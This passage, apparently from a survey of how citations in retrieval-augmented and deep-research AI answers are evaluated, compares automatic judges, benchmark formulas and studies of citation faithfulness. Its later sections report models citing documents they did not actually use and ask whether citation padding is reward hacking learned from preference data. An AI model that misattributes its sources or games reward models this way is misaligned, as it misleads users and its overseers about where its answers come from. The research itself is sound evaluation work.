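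Part of that gap reflects different aims. CiteEval-Auto follows the annotators' guidelines, which include the credibility of sources, while ALCE's scores weren't designed to measure it. Two other methods in the comparison, both using GPT-4o, better isolate the effect of the judge model. One judged each citation separately and reached a correlation of 0.221, no better than the old entailment model. The other judged all of a statement's citations together and reached 0.526. The two methods also differed in other details, but a stronger model evidently doesn't help much when it assesses joint evidence one piece at a time.

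### Evidence spread over several documents

In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 25 automatic judges on this kind of evidence. They started with a database of linked facts and extracted those needed to answer a question. To create faulty evidence, they deleted a necessary fact, changed the answer or substituted unrelated facts. They then used ChatGPT to rewrite the facts as passages. Each of the resulting 161,000 examples is labelled supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant.

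Without example cases in its prompt, GPT-4o chose the right label for 68% of statements that needed one document. The figure was 59% when the evidence formed a chain, as in the question about the coup in Kinshasa, and 47% when facts from several documents had to converge on the same answer. Adding examples to the prompt raised the single-document figure to 73% but lowered the other two to 56% and 45%. Random guessing among the four labels would give roughly 25%, so GPT-4o was a weak judge but better than chance. Buchmann and Gurevych cite these results as a reason to distrust automatic judges. They instead use questions with known evidence, and score citations only where the answer is correct.

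Judges most often went wrong by accepting partial support as full support. Shared keywords also misled them. Some accepted a passage about a video game's designer as support for a claim about the game's soundtrack because both mentioned the game.

Such an error can reverse the scores in the Maugham example. If the judge wrongly accepts document 1, which gives only the birth date, as sufficient, the under-cited "[1]" gets perfect recall and precision. The correct "[1][2]" then has a precision of only 1/2, because document 2 appears irrelevant. If the judge instead wrongly rejects documents 1 and 2 together, "[1][2]" scores 0 on both measures.

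Fine-tuning on the generated examples raised the accuracy of several small models above 90%, but little of the gain carried over to real answers. On 215 hand-labelled cases from ALCE, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 out of 1, against 0.36 for an existing judge of the same size. Further training on a small number of real cases raised its score to 0.52. A few hundred labelled examples from the builder's own system may improve a judge more than a large synthetic set.

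### Newer judges and human labels

Some later judges agree with people much more often. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify citation problems in five tasks, with 200 samples per task, and found kappas of 0.788 to 0.879 against the majority of three annotators. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges, including GPT-5.2, with two annotators. The judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with the other on 80.4% to 90.2%. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled, so human disagreement probably explains much of the remaining difference.

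Judges also err in different directions. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one of these annotators had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. The judges that Hu and colleagues tested often did the opposite, accepting partial support as full support. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even under the same formula.

Taking a majority vote among several judges doesn't solve this. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that each judge has its own threshold for support, and that averaging the thresholds doesn't bring them closer to the truth. It instead ties the score to reference labels and bounds the remaining error.

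A builder can make a simple version of this correction by labelling a sample by hand and measuring how often the judge flags too much or too little. If a judge with the error rates that Gao and colleagues measured flagged 20% of citations as irrelevant, a better estimate would be 20% × 0.661 / 0.756, or about 17.5%. The correction applies only to answers similar to the labelled ones, so a new model or subject needs a new sample. The sample should include statements that depend on several documents, because a judge can agree well with the human labels overall and still fail on those statements.

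### Scores for long research reports

Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write reports that may contain a hundred or more citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates these agents on 100 research tasks and checks their citations with a procedure called FACT. A language model extracts each statement and the web address it cites. If several statements make the same point from the same address, the model keeps one. Software then downloads the page, and the model decides whether it supports the statement.

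*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the formulas. For task t, let u(t) be the number of distinct pairs of statement and address, and s(t) the number of those pairs that the model judges supported. Over T tasks,

citation accuracy = (1/T) Σ s(t)/u(t),

effective citations = (1/T) Σ s(t).

Citation accuracy resembles precision but is stricter, because each page must support the whole statement alone. If a report cites documents 1 and 2 for Maugham's age, FACT creates two pairs, and a careful judge rejects both because neither document is enough alone. The citation is correct, but its accuracy is 0. If the report cites documents 4 and 5 instead, both pairs pass, and the report gains two effective citations for one fact. Removing duplicates doesn't prevent this, because the documents have different addresses.

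*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which presents its own research agent, makes both objections. When its team changed the evaluation setting, two versions of the agent had almost the same accuracy (90.51% and 90.41%), so the team attributes most of the earlier difference to judging citations one at a time. The team had an interest in explaining a lower score, but the Maugham example shows that the problem is real.

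In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report at 81% accuracy, and Perplexity Deep Research averaged 31 at 90%. Gemini's reports may have contained far more evidence, more repeated support for the same facts, or both. Reporting the number of distinct supported statements alongside the number of citations would help distinguish these possibilities. Du and colleagues used human raters to test their report-quality score, but not FACT.

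ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examine, stays closer to ALCE. To measure recall, its judge reads excerpts from all the sources cited for a claim and decides whether together they fully support it. Precision counts every citation that supports the claim fully or partly. Under these rules, "[1][2]" scores 1 on both, while "[1]" has a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, so under-citation is no longer confused with irrelevance. When a system provides only the title of a source, the judge can award half credit. This is generous, because a title rarely shows that a specific claim is true.

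FACT also ignores statements without citations. Xu and colleagues found that LongCite-8B scored 0.846 when they considered only cited statements, but 0.559 when they also penalized missing citations. *ResearcherBench* (2025) addresses this with two scores. Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources support, and groundedness measures how much of the report has citations.

*ReportBench* (2025) also checks whether uncited statements are true, using language models with web access. For OpenAI Deep Research, 78.9% of cited statements matched their sources and 95.8% of uncited statements were correct. The two rates can't be compared directly, because a cited statement can be true and still fail if its source doesn't contain it. The statements that a report leaves uncited may also be easier to get right.

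## Scoring the answer separately from its citations

Citation scores measure whether the cited documents support an answer, so they can be perfect for a false answer or zero for a true one. If a benchmark also has a known right answer to each question, an evaluator can sort every response into one of four cells, according to whether the answer is correct and whether its citations support it. This table uses the earlier question of Maugham's age, including the hypothetical document 6, which wrongly gives it as 46.

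| | Citations support the answer | Citations don't support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "45 [1][2]" | "45 [1]" |
| **Wrong answer** | "46 [6]" | "44 [1][2]" |

The cells need different fixes. The answer "45 [1]" only needs another citation. The answer "46 [6]" accurately reports a bad source, so the problem is in the collection or the retriever. In "44 [1][2]", the model cited the right documents but got the subtraction wrong. A reader who opens those documents can find the error.

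A blended score, such as the average of answer correctness and citation support, can't tell a builder which repair to make, because systems with opposite weaknesses can get the same score, as with F1. Reporting both figures helps, but it still leaves out how they overlap. Here are two imaginary systems that each answered 100 questions:

| | Right, supported | Right, unsupported | Wrong, supported | Wrong, unsupported |
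|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| System B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Both systems gave 70 correct answers and 70 supported ones. A reader who accepts only supported answers from system A accepts only correct answers. With system B, the same rule accepts 70 answers, of which 40 are correct, and the 30 it rejects are all correct. An evaluation should therefore report all four counts: correct and supported, correct but unsupported, incorrect but supported, and incorrect and unsupported.

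### Checking the citations of correct answers

Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark, CiteControl, that concentrates on the top row of the first table. Every question comes with a known answer and a known set of evidence documents, so the scores don't depend on an entailment judge. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they tested 18 models from five families on four datasets, with about 20 documents per question:

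- RepliQA has questions whose answer appears word for word in one document.
- BoolQ-M has yes-or-no questions that also need one document. Buchmann and Gurevych made it from an older dataset, BoolQ, by having a language model replace real names with fictional ones.
- MuSiQue has questions that need a chain of two to four Wikipedia paragraphs.
- NeoQA has multiple-choice questions about invented news articles. Some need a chain of two articles, and others ask for the time between two events, much like the Maugham question.

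The scoring has three steps:

1. Set aside the questions that the model answered wrongly. An answer counts as right if it scores above 0.7 on the dataset's own measure, which is either word overlap with the known answer or an exact match.
2. If the evidence set E contains n documents, keep only the model's first n + 1 citations, and call them C.
3. Compute |C ∩ E| / |E|, the share of the evidence that the model cited, and average it over the remaining questions.

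This recall gives partial credit, while ALCE's is all or nothing for each statement. If the known evidence is {1,2}, "45 [1]" scores 1/2 here and 0 under ALCE. The limit in step 2 stops a model from getting full recall by citing all 20 documents. But it allows one unnecessary citation, so "[1][2][3]" scores 1, and CiteControl can't detect mild over-citation. The method also requires that the documents contain only one good set of evidence. Otherwise, a model could correctly cite "[4]" for Maugham's age and score 0.

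GPT-5.2 scored 100 on both single-document datasets, and every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95. On NeoQA, GPT-5.2 scored 93.8. All the models scored lower on MuSiQue than on the single-document datasets. Here is a selection of the MuSiQue results (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Correct answers | Recall, all questions | Recall, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
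| GPT-5.2 | 68.6 | 80.2 | 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8 | 66.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4 | 62.5 | 76.1 |
| Phi-4 | 36.3 | 64.7 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.7 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6 | 41.1 | 49.1 |

Leaving out the wrong answers raised citation recall for every model on this dataset. Buchmann and Gurevych say the largest increase was about 14 points, for Qwen3-32B, but their own figures for Qwen3-4B differ by 19. A model that overlooks a document will often answer wrongly and fail to cite it, and recall over all answers counts that as a citation problem.

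Filtering makes it harder to compare models, because each one is scored on a different set of questions. Phi-4 appears to cite slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B, but it answered far fewer questions correctly, and those were probably the easier ones. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both models answered correctly.

Average recall also makes GPT-5.2's citations look more complete than they are. The model left out at least one evidence document for 504 of the questions it answered correctly (about 30%), so a reader couldn't have verified those answers from the cited documents alone. On those questions, it cited one document too few on average, and about 89% of the documents it did cite were right.

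All 18 models under-cited in this way on MuSiQue. They usually cited the document containing the answer and missed the earlier links in the chain, as in the example of the coup in Kinshasa. On NeoQA, most models did better on questions about time spans, where no single document contains the answer, than on questions that require a chain. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document states the answer in plain words, models cite it and overlook the others. Models also had little trouble citing evidence for BoolQ-M, where the answer is "yes" or "no", so they can cite a document that doesn't contain the wording of the answer.

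The retrieval program Dragon, given the question and the right answer, found 70.4% of the MuSiQue evidence. Only five of the 18 models cited more of it. The comparison favours Dragon, which ranks every document and so always returns n + 1 of them, while a model may cite fewer. Still, the result suggests that the documents models fail to cite are often easy to find. Buchmann and Gurevych's repair method, Citention, combines a model's own citations with retrieval scores.

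### Right answers from memory

A RAG system can answer correctly without help from its documents. GPT-5.2 answered 91.3% of the original BoolQ questions correctly with documents and 83.3% without them. With fictional names in place of the real ones, its accuracy was 90.6% with documents and 45.2% without, which is no better than guessing. An evaluator who used the original questions would credit the RAG system for many answers that the model could give without the documents.

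A model can even score higher on ordinary correctness measures by ignoring its documents. Suppose a question's full answer has four correct claims, and the retrieved documents contain only two of them. A model that relies on the documents can score at most 50%, while one that supplies the other two from memory can score 100%. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Score, a measure designed to remove this advantage.

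Let G be the correct claims for a question, D the claims that its documents contain, and R the claims in the model's answer. The ordinary score is |G ∩ R| / |G|. Trust-Score replaces it with

|G ∩ D ∩ R| / |G ∩ D|,

so both models in the example can reach 100%. The full measure has three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Answer correctness averages this fraction once over the questions that the model answered and once over those that the documents can answer. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.
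- Refusal quality measures how well the model separates the questions it should answer from those it should refuse. A question is answerable if the documents support at least one correct claim.
- Citation quality is the F1 of ALCE's citation precision and recall.

Trust-Score is the plain average of the three. The refusal part matters because retrieval often fails. In the team's version of ASQA, 338 of the 948 questions could not be answered from the five documents provided for each.

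Averaging reintroduces the blending problem, as these results for Llama-3-8B on ASQA show. FRONT is the training method from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, and Trust-Align is Song and colleagues' method.

| Method | Questions answered | Correctness | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with two examples | 1.5% | 3.0 | 28.6 | 86.5 | 39.4 |
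| Answer from memory, then cite | 77.5% | 33.0 | 53.3 | 28.0 | 38.1 |
| FRONT | 99.1% | 62.3 | 41.6 | 66.1 | 56.7 |
| Trust-Align | 56.4% | 53.9 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 69.2 |

With the two-example prompt, the model answered about 14 of the 948 questions. It still scored higher than the version that answered 77.5% of them, because the few answers it gave had excellent citations. Trust-Align scored more than 12 points higher than FRONT overall, but 8 points lower on answer correctness. A builder who wants more questions answered might reasonably prefer FRONT.

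Trust-Score doesn't remove the effect of memory entirely. If the model has memorized a claim that the documents also contain, it gets full credit even without using them. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it could explain why GPT-4 scored higher than their models on answer correctness for ASQA but 5 points lower on citations. They also note that many applications call for a model to add information from memory. Builders of those applications could allow claims from memory if the answer labels them, and score them separately.

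### Whether the model used the document it cites

A correct answer with fully supporting citations can still be post-rationalized, if the model produced the answer from what it learned in training and then cited documents that agree with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. Reading the answer and its sources is not enough to check for causal influence.

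The team therefore tested whether irrelevant edits to the documents would change the citations. They asked Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, questions from the Natural Questions dataset. After the model answered, they copied a phrase from its answer, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of another document and asked again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was retrieved but not previously cited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

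The widely quoted figure of 57% is thus how often a test designed to induce unfaithful citations succeeded, and the share of such citations in ordinary answers may be much smaller. Wallat and colleagues also tested only one model on one dataset, and they assumed that the added phrase didn't change how the model produced its answer.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

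Planting words in an uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions and 14.8% on HAGRID, another set of questions about Wikipedia. The rate was 9.1% on QAMPARI, where questions have many answers, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. These rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found. One reason is that Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, whereas Wallat and colleagues counted only cases where the phrase reappeared. This explains at most part of the gap, so the model and the citation format probably matter too. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the planted passage could be cited only if it replaced the original.

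The control run mattered most for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. Without planted words, the model cited these passages every time, because the test had selected passages that were already cited. With planted words, it cited them somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers, which therefore doesn't show that the words caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the original claim, the planted words accounted for 11% to 20%.

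Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model and the third slightly more often, so better answers evidently don't guarantee more faithful citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in both planting experiments. A model that cites the passage containing the planted words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Nobody has checked by hand how often that explains the result.

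### What triggers a citation inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. The instructions told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

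They then used activation patching, which copies some of the numbers that the model computes in one run into the same place in the other run. If the copied numbers make the model start a citation when it otherwise wouldn't, that part of the model influences citing. The researchers measured this by how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket to a full stop after the answer. Let L be that preference. The effect of copying from the run with the relevant document is

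(L after copying − L with the irrelevant document) / (L with the relevant document − L with the irrelevant document),

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the copied numbers fully restore the citation.

No single component controlled citation. Early in the computation, the model marked "Uganda" in the document and carried the mark to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the model's internal values at that word in the question was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites depends largely on matching names between question and document, and that this matching may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

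They tested the components by strengthening or weakening them. Strengthening them by a fifth restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents, but the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

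This is good evidence that these parts of the model influence citing, but weaker evidence that its citations are unfaithful. van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't show that answering and citing are separate processes. Their irrelevant documents were also about entirely different subjects. A document about Uganda that never mentions its capital would be a better test of name matching, because a model that only matched names would still cite it. They also mapped the citing process in only one small model, with one document at a time.

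### Changing the facts in the documents

A citation can follow the wrong cue even when the answer came from the documents. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where answers came from by changing facts in the documents and checking whether the answers changed. In the Maugham example, an evaluator could change the novel's publication year from 1919 to 1949 in every document and ask for the year again. A model that answers "1949" used the documents, and one that still answers "1919" used its memory.

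The team ran this test on six models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 800 questions from ASQA for each. Of the answers they could classify, 1.2% to 15.7% came from memory, depending on the model. The rate generally rose with size among the five Qwen models, from 1.2% to 13.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the documents. Those citations were necessarily wrong, because the edited documents no longer contained the figure.

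The rates depend on how large the changes are. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the team moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years, perhaps because implausible dates are easier to reject. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B responded more usefully, reporting both the altered figure and the one it remembered and flagging that the source seemed wrong.

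A small oversight can also distort the results. At first, the team changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. The entailment models were probably too weak, because the cited passages in this experiment contradicted the answers from memory, and a competent entailment model should have rejected those citations. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that the failure is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a document that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary documents, which support the answer whether or not the model used them.

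The team's best detector compared the model's confidence in the disputed figure with and without the documents. It beat chance but wasn't accurate enough to use, because it mostly measured what the model could already recall from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the figure without documents for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered documents for 191 of those, so a model that can recall a fact evidently won't always rely on memory when it has a document to read.

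The editing test is practical for builders because it needs only a copy of the documents, not access to the model's internals. It is most useful for facts that change, such as prices or company policies, because a model answering from memory may give an outdated answer and cite the current document.

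## Why models cite more documents than they need

A model may write "[1][2][3]" after a sentence about Maugham's age even when documents 1 and 2 fully support it. One possible explanation is that raters favour answers with more citations, a reward model trained on their preferences learns to score such answers higher, and a language model trained on those scores learns to add citations it doesn't need. Researchers have tested the claim about raters on tens of thousands of votes. There is much less evidence about reward models, and the effect on the language model's training is still an inference.

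Every model that Buchmann and Gurevych tested on chains of documents made the opposite error and cited too few. The explanation fits this error too, because raters who go by the number of citations have no reason to prefer "[1][2]" to "[1][3]". They would encourage extra citations without making the evidence more complete.

### Whether raters favour more citations

The main evidence that models cite more documents than they need comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 12,652 votes on 13 models. The votes came from a public website where people put a question to two unnamed models with web search, compare the answers and vote for one. The site's 11,650 users came from 136 countries.

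The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry formula. Here r is the overall strength of the model that wrote the answer, and an extra term lets citations shift the result:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + βx)).

In this formula, x is the difference in citation count between the two answers, measured in standard deviations, and β is a coefficient fitted to the votes. The fitted value was 0.209, where 0 would mean that the number of citations made no difference. When two equally strong models write answers that differ by one standard deviation in citation count, the answer with more citations wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.209), or about 55%. A difference of two standard deviations raises that to 60%. The formula gives each model its own strength, so the result can't be explained simply by better models citing more.

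Users' preference for answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209, could partly reflect length. Users also favoured longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334, and longer answers have room for more citations. The paper doesn't say whether the 0.209 is adjusted for length. The preference for more citations was strongest when users asked for analysis, and not significant when they asked for practical guidance such as help with debugging.

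Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to label the pages cited in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Users tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant ones (0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The team concludes that users may be swayed simply by the presence of citations.

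Each coefficient is per standard deviation of its own count, and the two counts may vary by different amounts, so the near-equality doesn't show that users valued one irrelevant citation as much as one supporting citation. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were also close to the subject, and the claims citing them went only slightly beyond what the pages contained, so a user would have had to read the page carefully to notice.

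Researchers voted differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes on a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Both models worked from the same 30 excerpts, and the software removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points, so the raters had fewer superficial differences to react to. The table converts the coefficients from both sites into win rates for equally strong models.

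| Difference of one standard deviation in | Search Arena: coefficient | Win rate | SciArena: coefficient | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% | −0.154* | 46% |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 54% |

*Includes contradicting citations, which Search Arena counted separately.

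The researchers gave almost no credit for the number of citations, and bad citations counted against an answer about as much as good ones counted for it.

### Distinct sources and repeated citations

Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, keeping those with a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly the citations are spread over different sources. They measured diversity with Shannon entropy,

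diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. A two-sentence answer that cites "[1][2]" after both sentences has four citations and a diversity of 1. If it cites "[1][2]" after one sentence and "[4][5]" after the other, it still has four citations, but its diversity is 2.

The analysis also included the answer's length, how much of its content was missing from the other answer, and the age of its sources. With the other features held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in citation count lowered it by 3.5 points. The diversity result is fragile because its 95% confidence interval, from 0.1 to 3.5 points, comes close to zero. The interval for citation count runs from −5.3 to −1.8 points.

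A second dataset, ResearchQA, showed the same pattern with larger effects. It has only 169 usable comparisons, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with votes from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. Diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, and citation count lowered it by 6.5, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Citation mismatch, here meaning only that markers and reference entries don't match, lowered it by 10.1 points.

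Zhao and colleagues found that citation count had a slightly positive effect on SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect in votes from the same site. Hou and colleagues controlled for citation diversity, which probably explains most of the difference. Citing a new source usually raises both the count and the diversity, so it brings a loss from the higher count and a gain from the added diversity. Citing the same source again raises the count without adding a source, and the negative coefficient mainly reflects these repeated citations.

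The estimates therefore don't show that experts mark answers down for over-citation. Changing "[1][2]" to "[1][2][3]" adds a new source. If such additions raised both measures by one standard deviation, the estimates would imply a net loss of just under 2 points on SciArena and a net gain of about 5 points on ResearchQA. Neither analysis measured whether the answer needed the extra source.

Experts can also favour long lists of references. *OmniScientist* (2025), a project to automate research, invited PhD students and faculty to vote on literature reviews written by AI systems. It reports that reviews with more citations consistently did better and that a wide gap in citation count was almost decisive. It gives no coefficients and doesn't separate the effect of citations from that of length or coverage. But the result is plausible, because people who ask for a literature review want to find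 many papers. A review with only five references may be inadequate even if they support every sentence in it.

### An experiment on trust

The answers in all these comparisons differed in many ways besides their citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied only the citations. In March 2024, 303 people asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions each and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The software cut each answer to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations, depending on the person's randomly assigned group. The citations linked either to web pages that a search had found for that answer or to pages from other participants' questions.

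Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographic differences, random citations reduced trust by 0.27 points compared with relevant ones. Having any citations added 0.39 points, so answers with random citations were still estimated to be trusted slightly more than answers with none.

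Participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked random citations, their average trust rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the rating for answers without citations.

These results are probably less certain than they look, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent. Each person gave about ten of them, and some people rate more generously than others. The small difference between one citation and five is therefore weak evidence that the number of citations has no effect.

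### Why the studies disagree

Members of the public can see how many citations an answer has, but most won't find out whether the sources support it. Researchers are more likely to notice a paper that doesn't belong, which could explain why irrelevant citations helped answers on Search Arena and hurt them on SciArena. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the voters in *OmniScientist* were experts too. The user's request also matters.

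The studies also differ in what they can show about cause and effect. On Search Arena, answers with more citations might have won votes because a good search produced both more citations and better information. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching citations to answers the chatbot had already written. But each participant saw only one number of citations throughout the experiment. Someone comparing two answers side by side can easily see that one has five citations and the other has one, and may give the difference more weight.

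These results probably mean that people want at least some citations, and that the public gives modest extra credit for more. Researchers care more about whether the citations are relevant and varied. None of these studies tested over-citation directly by showing raters identical text with "[1][2]" and "[1][2][3]".

### What a reward model can learn from the votes

If thorough answers tend to win and also tend to have more citations, a reward model can learn to reward citations even if no rater cared about them. Hou and colleagues make the general point that an automatic judge can come to rely on a feature that didn't cause the preference. The correlation between citations and votes in Search Arena is therefore a reason for caution when training on such votes, even if the citations didn't cause them.

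Reward models are known to favor other superficial features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes models that score answers higher for length, whether or not it helps the reader, and for bold text or exclamation marks. Citation markers are as easy to detect as bold text, so a similar bias toward them is plausible, but these findings are not evidence about citations.

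Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested citations more directly with a preference model that saw only their surface features, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time. Post-training is the set of stages that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that the preference came from quantity. An evaluator that sees only surface features can therefore reward quantity. The reward models that developers use see the whole answer and may behave differently.

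Hou and colleagues gave four full-scale judges the same comparisons as the human raters, in both orders. Llama, Gemma and Qwen were general-purpose models. Skywork was a 70-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on a benchmark of reward models for RAG. None of the four could open the cited sources. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning on SciArena, in percentage points per standard deviation.

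| Judge | Diversity of sources | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* |

*Not statistically significant.

None of the four judges significantly rewarded the number of citations, and Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, penalized it heavily. This contradicts the simple claim that reward models favour answers with more citations. But all four gave more credit for diversity than the researchers did. A model trained on Gemma's or Qwen's scores could therefore gain by spreading its citations over more documents, including unnecessary ones. With Skywork as the judge, the penalty for the extra citations could outweigh that gain. Developers can't assume that different reward models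 will have the same effect on citations.

On ResearchQA, the judges also didn't share the human raters' strong dislike of mismatched citation markers. The estimated effect was +0.1 points for Llama and −2.3 for Gemma, neither significant, compared with −10.1 for the human raters. Training a model on the preferences of judges like these would do little to correct errors such as a "[6]" that has no entry in the reference list.

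Hou and colleagues then tested whether the judges reacted to errors in the reference list. They introduced errors into the list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the answer's text and numbered markers unchanged. Changing publication years to future years, changing them to wrong past years or shuffling the words in titles made all four judges less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping web addresses between references lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

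The judges evidently read the reference list, but this doesn't mean they check it. A judge can see that a shuffled title is wrong just by reading it, but has to open swapped addresses to notice the error. Wrong past years also did more damage than future years with every judge, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Future years should have done more damage if the judges were checking whether the dates were possible. The judges may have remembered the real dates of some papers, or random past years may have made the sources look outdated.

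Replacing human raters with a language model can change which citation habits a system learns. Zhao and colleagues measured how often models chose the same answer as researchers in 2,000 SciArena comparisons. The best model, OpenAI's o3, agreed 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Newer models may agree more often, but a model that usually agrees with researchers could still favour long or varied reference lists.

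### Whether training raises the number of citations

Training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. When training maximizes a reward but penalizes drift from the starting model, the ideal outcome follows a formula that Rafailov and colleagues use in their DPO paper: the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/λ),

where r is now the reward for the answer and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model is equally likely to write an answer with or without some extra citations, and that the reward model gives the version with them 0.209 more. If λ is 1, the trained model writes that version 55% of the time, matching the raters. If λ is 0.1, it does so 89% of the time, because e^2.09 is about 8. Real training only approximates this ideal, and the example assumes that the reward model has learned to reward the citations themselves.

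The closest evidence on what happens in practice comes from Naboulsi, which followed three families of open models through post-training. The models first learned to imitate demonstration answers, then went through DPO on preference pairs and a final stage, which for the two Tülu models was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage, the model answered 900 questions about case law, science and medicine under four prompts. The table gives the average number of citations per answer.

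| Model | Before post-training | After demonstrations | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The number of citations rose by between 53% and 75% during DPO and then hardly changed. This is consistent with preference data encouraging citations and the reward for correct answers not doing so. More than half of the rise came from answers that would previously have had no citations. Among answers with at least one, the average number of citations rose by only 19% to 26%.

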